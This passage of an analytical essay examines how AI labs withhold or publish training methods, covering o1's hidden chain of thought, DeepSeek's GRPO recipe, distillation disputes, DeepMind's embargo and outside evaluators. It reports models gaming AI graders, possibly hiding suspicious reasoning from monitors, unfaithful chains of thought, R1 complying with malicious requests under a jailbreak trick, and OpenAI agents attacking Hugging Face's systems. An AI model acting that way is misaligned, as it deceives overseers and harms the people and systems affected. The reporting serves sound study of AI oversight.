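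OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. This was a good idea, and close to what we'd expect if safety were the motive. But the report didn't name the advisers or commit OpenAI to following their advice or publishing it. It also didn't set a deadline, although the GPT-2 announcement had included one.

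### What other labs disclosed, and what came next

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 broke sharply with common practice. A late-2022 study of nine models similar to GPT-3 found that even leading companies almost always published their architecture and training settings. The study suggested that they did so to make their results credible and to help with hiring. The companies were much less willing to share code, data and weights.

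It also estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's settings would have saved someone copying it about 8% of the computation, or roughly $440,000. Published training code would have saved EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, about two months on its own model, but Meta only about two weeks. These are one researcher's guesses, with wide margins of error. They suggest that a shortage of chips and skilled engineers was a bigger obstacle than missing details, at least for labs copying a known design. Disclosing a new training method could save other labs far more.

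The study's author also made forecasts, which have held up well so far. The author saw a 70% chance that in every following year the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average than they had in 2022. The GPT-4 report appeared a few months later. OpenAI did publish the weights of two models in 2025, but they were weaker than its best. The author also saw a 65% chance that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. Google has since kept the weights of its main Gemini models private and published those of a family of smaller models, Gemma.

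The author underestimated how quickly the incentives to publish training details would weaken. But he expected other groups to keep replicating the leading labs' models and publishing the results for at least five more years, and four years later they still are. Meta did so with its Llama models, and Chinese labs such as DeepSeek followed.

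## OpenAI's hidden reasoning and DeepSeek's published method

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. It kept the training method secret and showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 at mathematics, and published a paper explaining how to train it. These two releases are the closest thing we have to a test of how long a reasoning method stays secret.

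### Why OpenAI hid the chain of thought

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a contest for strong high school mathematicians in the US, compared with 12% for the company's previous model. OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It didn't describe the algorithm, the training problems or the scoring.

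OpenAI said it decided to hide the raw chain of thought after weighing several factors, including monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage.

OpenAI explained only the first in detail. It hoped to read the chains for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating a user. This works only if the model writes its reasoning freely, so OpenAI didn't want to train the chain to be polite or follow company policy. But a chain without that training may contain things a company wouldn't want its customers to see, so OpenAI hid it.

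DeepSeek's experience suggests the worry was reasonable. R1 shows its chain of thought to everyone, and DeepSeek trained that chain to be pleasant to read. It rewarded the model for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance, and had people rewrite sample chains in a conversational style. It also scored both the chain and the answer for harmlessness. A model trained like this may learn to leave suspicious thoughts out of its chain, whether or not it still acts on them.

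However, monitoring is a reason to hide the chain from customers, not from outside safety researchers, who could have read it under a confidentiality agreement. Hiding the chain also doesn't guarantee that nobody trains on it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the AI graders in some of OpenAI's later training could see the chains, which they weren't supposed to grade. OpenAI did keep working on monitoring. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading the chain can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only a model's actions and answers.

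User experience is the weakest of the three reasons. A summary is easier to read than a rambling chain of thought, but OpenAI could have offered both. Some users wanted the full version. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, complained that customers had to pay for reasoning they couldn't see.

Competitive advantage was a strong reason for OpenAI to hide o1's chains, because a rival can train its own model on another model's chains. In the January version of its paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of improving a small Alibaba model. Reinforcement learning brought the model's AIME score to 47%, while training it on R1's chains brought the score to about 73%. Anyone could have tried the same method with o1's chains if they had been public.

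OpenAI's three reasons all concern the chain of thought, and it gave none for withholding the training method. Monitoring can't be a reason to withhold the method, because a company can publish an algorithm without revealing its models' chains of thought. The remaining candidates are commercial advantage and perhaps fear of a faster AI race, though OpenAI didn't mention a race. It also set no date for releasing the method and named no outside reviewer.

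### How DeepSeek's method works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had already published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. The new paper showed the results of applying it to a very large model for thousands of steps.

1. The model writes 16 separate answers, each with its own chain of thought.
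2. A program scores every answer by fixed rules. A correct answer to a mathematics problem gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0. The model also earns points for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. The program takes each answer's score, subtracts the average score of the group, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. The result is the answer's "advantage".
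4. Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, if *r* is an answer's score, then

advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model writes only four answers, and they score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the first and last.

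A correct answer counts for more when few answers are correct. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Two safeguards keep the training stable. One limits how much credit the model can get for changing an answer's probability in a single update. The other is a small penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaces every 400 steps. DeepSeek gives the settings for both and warns that a badly chosen limit either prevents the model from learning much of what it could or makes the training unstable.

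GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less computation than PPO, the usual algorithm. PPO trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict from a partial answer how well the full answer will score. This is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the first model may correct a mistake and change course halfway through. GRPO has no second model and instead compares answers with each other. In DeepSeek's own test, carefully tuned PPO performed almost as well as GRPO, but the tuning took extra computation.

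DeepSeek also said it hadn't used another AI model to score the reasoning problems because, during long training, the model being trained learns to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem. When DeepSeek did use an AI grader for general helpfulness, the grader's scores rose while the model got worse at programming contests. Because DeepSeek published this warning, other labs can learn from it without repeating the experiment.

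### What the training achieved

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero without showing it any human examples of how to reason. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The share of 2024 AIME problems that R1-Zero solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7%.

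The chains of thought also grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training, without having been taught to, it started using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over a step.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make the final R1, DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected examples, including ordinary writing and factual questions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. o1 scored higher on a test of graduate-level science, with 75.7% to R1's 71.5%.

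The AIME scores may be slightly inflated. The base model's training data ran until July 2024, after the contest, so it may have included some of the problems. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word but admits that it couldn't catch paraphrases. A better check is a Chinese olympiad held after the cutoff. R1 scored 78.8% on it, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 43.2%, so most of the improvement must have been real.

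### What it cost and what DeepSeek kept back

*Nature* published a revised version of the paper in September 2025, which gave the cost of training for the first time.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

A company starting from nothing couldn't have made R1 for $294,000. DeepSeek based that figure on an assumed rental price for the chips and left out salaries and its pilot experiments on a smaller model. The largest omission was the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

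But the reasoning stage cost only about 5% as much as the base model, which matters for deciding what to publish because any company with a good base model could afford to add reasoning once it knew how. DeepSeek had released the weights of its own base model in December 2024, so companies without one could use that one.

DeepSeek published much more than OpenAI, but not everything.

| | OpenAI's o1 | DeepSeek's R1 |
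|---|---|---|
| Test results | Published | Published |
| Basic idea | Published in general terms | Published |
| Algorithm, settings and stages | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Withheld | Described, with samples |
| Training code | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Published |
| Chain of thought | Summary only | Shown in full |

This is typical of open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none included everything another developer would need to know about the data.

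DeepSeek had commercial reasons to be open. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that a developer short of chips can reach more users by letting other companies run its model. Krywko was writing about Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after announcing K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A well-known open model also attracts talented researchers, as Bostrom argued about openness in general.

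Unlike the bird flu review, the review at *Nature* led to more disclosure. The reviewers got DeepSeek to say more about its data and the model's safety, and to describe the model in less human terms. They couldn't keep the method from anyone, because it had been public for eight months. One reviewer, Subbarao Kambhampati, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* questions DeepSeek's claims about innovation and cost, as well as the review itself, and calls for independent audits.

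### What other researchers did with the method

Within days of DeepSeek publishing its method, a team at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan used a similar one to teach a small model to check its own work on a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a public project, Open-R1, to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. In September, the AI researcher Huan Sun said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired in part by R1.

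The larger replications showed that even a good paper can leave out a lot. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to the same small Alibaba model that DeepSeek had used. They got 30% on the AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47%. After several changes, such as skipping questions on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, they reached 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek. They published the improved version, DAPO, with its code and data. So a strong team needed no more than about two months to fill the gap in DeepSeek's recipe, and the field ended up with a better method than the original.

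Other variants followed quickly. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025), written within five months of R1's release, cites methods for making training more stable, controlling how long a model thinks, and cutting unnecessary steps from its reasoning. DeepSeek had admitted that R1 "overthinks" simple questions, and several of these methods address that fault.

In March 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues, mostly in Singapore, pointed out two mistakes in the original version of GRPO. The algorithm divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 words gets only a tenth as much penalty per word as one of 1,000 words. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.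 Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, and their models wrote shorter wrong answers.

The first mistake, a flaw in the algorithm, may have caused some of the growth in R1's reasoning chains. DeepSeek had presented that growth as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Outsiders could find the flaw only because DeepSeek had published the formula.

Researchers also learned about R1's safety from its weights and its visible chain of thought. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a newer version of R1 had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek had warned that R1 could give workable instructions for making explosives and that people who downloaded the model could train its safeguards away,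 so releasing the weights created some of the danger that it helped researchers measure.

OpenAI had said that monitoring a model's chain of thought would work if the chain was faithful to the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers tested this faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to questions and picking out the cases in which the model used the hint. R1's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 39% of those cases. The figure for Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%. In 2025 outside researchers could check faithfulness for R1 but not for o1, whose chains remained hidden.

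Publishing the method exposed mistakes and sped up research, as supporters of openness predict. It probably also made the race between labs closer, as Bostrom feared, because any lab with a good base model could now train it to reason. It's hard to say how much closer, because several labs already had reasoning models.

### How the secret got out

A lab can lose a secret method in four main ways, and they give its rivals different things.

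When a rival is trying to rediscover a lab's method on its own, the lab can slow it down only by giving fewer clues. OpenAI gave two valuable clues in September 2024, when it revealed that reasoning models worked and that reinforcement learning was the way to build them.

Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, including knowledge of what failed. California, where many leading labs are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The law forbids employees to take confidential files, but it's nearly impossible to stop a researcher from remembering that an approach didn't work.

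A thief can get the full training method, the code or the weights if the lab fails to protect them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages the year before and stolen details of its technology from staff discussions, though not from the systems where the company builds its models. Good security helps prevent theft, but it can't stop other researchers from discovering the same methods on their own.

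Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities but not the method used to train it. A company that trains on o1's answers may get a model that reasons well without learning how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI's method is then still secret but has lost much of its commercial value.

For reasoning models, rediscovery looks like the best explanation. DeepSeek had published the algorithm before o1 came out, and other teams have since shown that it works without any of OpenAI's data. Several labs also developed reasoning models at about the same time. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1's announcement, and claimed that it matched the first public version of o1 at mathematics. Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning model eight days later, and Google had one in December. Moonshot AI published an account of how it trained its own reasoning model in the same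 week as DeepSeek's paper.

OpenAI had no competitor for about ten weeks after it announced o1, and nobody published a comparable recipe for about 19 weeks. Both periods are far shorter than the two to sixteen years that cryptographic discoveries stayed secret in the 1970s and 1980s. They are also much shorter than the size of the advance would suggest. Epoch AI estimates a tenfold gain on some tests. At the pooled rate of progress of 2.5-fold a year, a gain of that size would have given OpenAI a lead of about two and a half years if nobody had rediscovered the method.

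Counting from the announcement of o1 understates how long OpenAI kept its method secret. News reports described a reasoning project at OpenAI as early as November 2023. If its researchers already had the main idea then, they kept it secret for about a year before a rival showed similar results. We still don't know whether OpenAI trained o1 the way DeepSeek trained R1. Parts of OpenAI's method may well still be secret, but rivals no longer need them to build a reasoning model.

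### The dispute over distillation

Soon after R1 came out, news outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. If it did, R1 would be weaker evidence of rediscovery.

DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it hadn't included any on purpose. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that this was true. Although the replications don't prove that DeepSeek avoided copying, he thought they showed that its recipe was probably good enough to work without it.

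The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The companies allegedly bought access through grey-market intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training costs misleading because they left out the value of the data it had taken.

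According to the agencies, DeepSeek used this data to train R1 and V3. But the models they list don't include o1, and most of them came out after R1's release in January 2025. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period the agencies give for DeepSeek's campaign. DeepSeek released updated versions of both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may mainly mean those. The list is therefore weak evidence that the original R1 copied o1. Hiding o1's chain of thought may even have worked, since DeepSeek couldn't get the full reasoning just by asking the model for it.

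The agencies recommended that American labs look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. The last idea is risky because a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing it.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had already started sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect attempts at distillation that broke their terms of service. Competitors can evidently exchange sensitive information through a neutral body when they all stand to gain. They might warn each other about dangerous training methods in a similar way, although the commercial incentive would be weaker.

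Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. The American agencies agree that the technique itself is legitimate, so the disagreement is about permission. China's commerce ministry has also said that many American companies distil Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported in July. The two cases differ somewhat, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone build on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

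Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

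A lab could prevent nearly all distillation by keeping its best models for its own use. But it would lose the income from selling them, and it would be developing powerful AI where few outsiders can see it, which Kokotajlo warned about.

### What the gap between open and closed models measures

People often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate how long AI secrets last. The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first equalled or beat its score to when the open model's weights became public. R1's gap was 130 days, the time since OpenAI first released o1.

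The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no other open-weight model had beaten it, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give different answers. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, while Mozilla measures how long a task each model can complete. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an undated tracker by yaroslavvb, follows another popular index. The somewhat older *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

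| Measurement | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| yaroslavvb, best open-weight model | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
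| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that open-weight developers do better on tests they can prepare for, so their models may be further behind in real use than the public scores imply.

Advances in method can narrow the gap between open and closed models. According to yaroslavvb, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the release of R1, a month later. The two sources use different tests, so the comparison is rough. But R1 was built on V3's base model, so an inexpensive stage of reinforcement learning seems to have closed much of the gap.

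But the gap measures secrecy only indirectly. It starts when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that the lab may have reached the same score in private months earlier. A secret can therefore be much older than the gap suggests. The end date is also imprecise, since a company may finish a model some time before it releases the weights. For example, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights ten days later.

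The gap also reflects factors other than methods. An open-weight developer with OpenAI's methods but a tenth of its chips would still be behind. One that distilled a closed model might catch up without learning any of its methods. Closed labs may also have a data advantage that publishing their methods would not remove. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users.

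Finally, the gap doesn't account for closed rivals. Google's first reasoning model came out a month before R1, but it doesn't appear in a comparison of open-weight models. If a lab mainly wants to keep a method from other leading labs, it should expect to lose its lead sooner than these figures suggest.

To measure secrecy directly, researchers would need to know when a lab found a method and when each rival started using it. The labs have those dates in their internal records and could give them to a trusted archive for release after five years, when the methods will have little commercial value left.

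## How Google DeepMind and other companies review papers

Senior leaders at OpenAI and DeepSeek decided what to publish about their reasoning models, but most papers go through a routine internal review that outsiders never see. The public knows most about Google DeepMind's review because scientists there described it to a newspaper.

### DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers also needed several approvals, though the company hasn't said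 how many. Management blocked some papers entirely.

A six-month embargo protects small advances better than large ones. At the pooled rate of 2.5-fold progress a year, the field's methods improve about 1.6-fold in six months, so a method with a multiplier of 1.6 or less has lost its value by the time the paper appears. A threefold gain would still give about eight months' head start. A company can therefore publish its many minor improvements after six months and lose almost no advantage, but has a strong reason to keep the rare big ones for longer. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

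Withholding an important training method is ambiguous under the test for mixed motives, but the scientists said the motive here was to keep DeepMind's edge over its competitors. The rules also sorted papers by strategic value rather than potential harm.

DeepMind also held back work that showed its models doing worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Safety can hardly explain this, because a paper that finds Gemini weaker than GPT-4 doesn't help anyone do harm, and Gemini's customers would want to read it. DeepMind would have a good reason to delay a paper that exposed a security flaw in Gemini, but only until it had fixed the flaw.

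DeepMind's decision to block research on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT is harder to explain. A company that only wanted to beat OpenAI would have published the research, and one that cared only about safety would have told OpenAI privately and published after a fix. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind didn't want to appear hostile. If two labs keep quiet about each other's faults to avoid retaliation, they protect their reputations but leave their users worse off.

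A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company doesn't block papers on security flaws, and routinely publishes them after giving the affected firm a chance to respond. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. Neither said why the company would hold back an unflattering comparison.

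### What other companies say and do

Anthropic gives safety as its reason for secrecy. It said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. The policy also suits its commercial interests, but Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research, some of which is useful to competitors. In its Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. This made models less harmful and saved money on human ratings, so a purely commercial lab would have had good reason to keep the method secret.

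OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this. OpenAI did publish less, but it also cited competition, which the charter hadn't given as a reason. The GPT-4 report named competition before safety when explaining why it withheld details, and OpenAI later listed competition among its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought.

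Meta was long the most open of the large American companies. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 reported the model's architecture, the amount of data and computation, and the number of hardware failures that interrupted training. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and cited safety. Meta was also spending billions of dollars to catch up with its rivals, so we can't tell how much safety influenced this position.

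Several Chinese labs still publish detailed technical reports. DeepSeek's report on V3 disclosed that training took 2,048 chips and about 2.8 million chip hours, the sort of figures OpenAI withheld for GPT-4. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 described a new algorithm that kept training stable for a very large model. A lab that wants developers to trust and adopt its open weights has a commercial reason to explain how it made them.

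Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure openness with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They ask 100 questions about what a company discloses, including its data, its computing, the model's abilities and risks, and how people use the model after release. Each satisfactory answer earns a point. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. By then the researchers had changed many of the questions and scored a somewhat different set of companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy.

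In the 2025 edition of the index, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek scored below OpenAI even though it had published R1's recipe and OpenAI had kept o1's recipe secret, because a company can earn many points for describing its usage policies and safety tests and loses only a few for hiding its best algorithm. The index measures reasonably well how much a company tells the public overall, but it is a poor guide to whether the company shares its training methods.

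### The cost to staff and universities

One researcher told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was "a career killer", and some said it was the direct reason they had left DeepMind.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, which may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

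The coincidence is weak evidence because so much else changed. Rivals offered very high salaries, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in 2023 and focused more of its work on Gemini. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google." Earlier in August, Fortune (2026) had reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that staff were fighting management over defence contracts. The ratio of hires to departures also partly reflects growth. Anthropic had the highest ratio in 2025, at 22 to 1, but its research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year, compared with 27% for DeepMind.

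Where people went is better evidence of why they left. In the year before Zeki's count, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who left mainly for the freedom to publish would be unlikely to choose Anthropic, which generally keeps its capabilities research private. Publication rules probably pushed out some researchers, especially those who started their own companies or preferred open-ended science, but money and dissatisfaction with Google seem to explain more of the departures.

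If the rules did drive people away, they also worked against their own purpose, because many of those people took what they knew to DeepMind's competitors.

Universities lose more than the companies do, because they can't hire these researchers or afford to run the experiments. DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Stanford or Berkeley, according to figures quoted by Sifted. Nobody seems to have measured how badly research has suffered since. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* suggests that private research is slowing the exchange of ideas that made the field so productive.

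Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, under the new rules. AlphaFold isn't a perfect example, since the reported embargo covered generative AI. But DeepMind had already become less open about AlphaFold. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use six months later.

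### Who controls what evaluators publish

If companies publish less, outside evaluators become more important because they can read unpublished work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei invited evaluators to work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the labs to meet, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

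Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that both companies had privately sought a large say over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. Another person said such disputes are hard to settle because the details a lab most wants to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

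*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

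OpenAI's review of an outside report gives some idea of how this works in practice. In August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face's systems. The investigators spent six days at the company and saw more than a thousand records of what the agents had done, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing the company's comments. They said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing else relevant to their conclusions. Comments from a report's subject often improve it, but readers will find a change of emphasis much harder to detect than a redaction.

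On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic was unusually candid in giving two separate reasons why it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious people, it said, and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive.

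Three weeks later METR published its results in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already published a review that found an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise that report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

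Anthropic let METR publish unwelcome conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been cut and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's reasoning.

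The missing evidence can matter even when every published sentence is true. Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had significantly sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Readers of the public version would not have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

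Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, objects to relying on trusted insiders at all. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books in private because they already agree on the rules, but AI risk researchers still have to work theirs out, which they can't do without seeing each other's evidence. This is a strong argument for publishing test results and descriptions of what went wrong. It applies to a training recipe only when the recipe is part of the evidence, for example when a certain reward has taught a model to cheat.

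On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the cuts in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She declined to provide it, but accepted that its absence made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) answered the same day that her reply reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

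Fear of a race or of losing customers could explain Anthropic's letter. Byrne's second request makes it a little easier to tell the two motives apart, because members of Parliament don't train AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak the report, but it could offer to let them read it in a secure room, much as the experts in Geneva read the bird flu papers.

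### What makes an internal review credible

A review is more credible if the people making the decision don't benefit from a particular outcome. DeepMind's managers decide whether to publish papers that compare Gemini with its rivals, and their success depends on Gemini. Outside evaluators have a milder conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but it pays Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

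Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this, and it can block harmless papers. If three managers must all approve a paper, and each independently rejects 20% of harmless ones, only about 51% of harmless papers will be approved. A company could instead have one small panel decide, with at least one member from outside the product teams, and let authors appeal to a senior scientist who doesn't work on the product. The cryptographers' study group of 1981 offered authors a similar second opinion.

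The panel should record whether it is withholding a paper because of possible harm, a trade secret or the company's reputation. Managers would probably block fewer papers if they had to sign a statement that a result made Gemini look bad. The company could keep these records private and let an outside evaluator check a sample.

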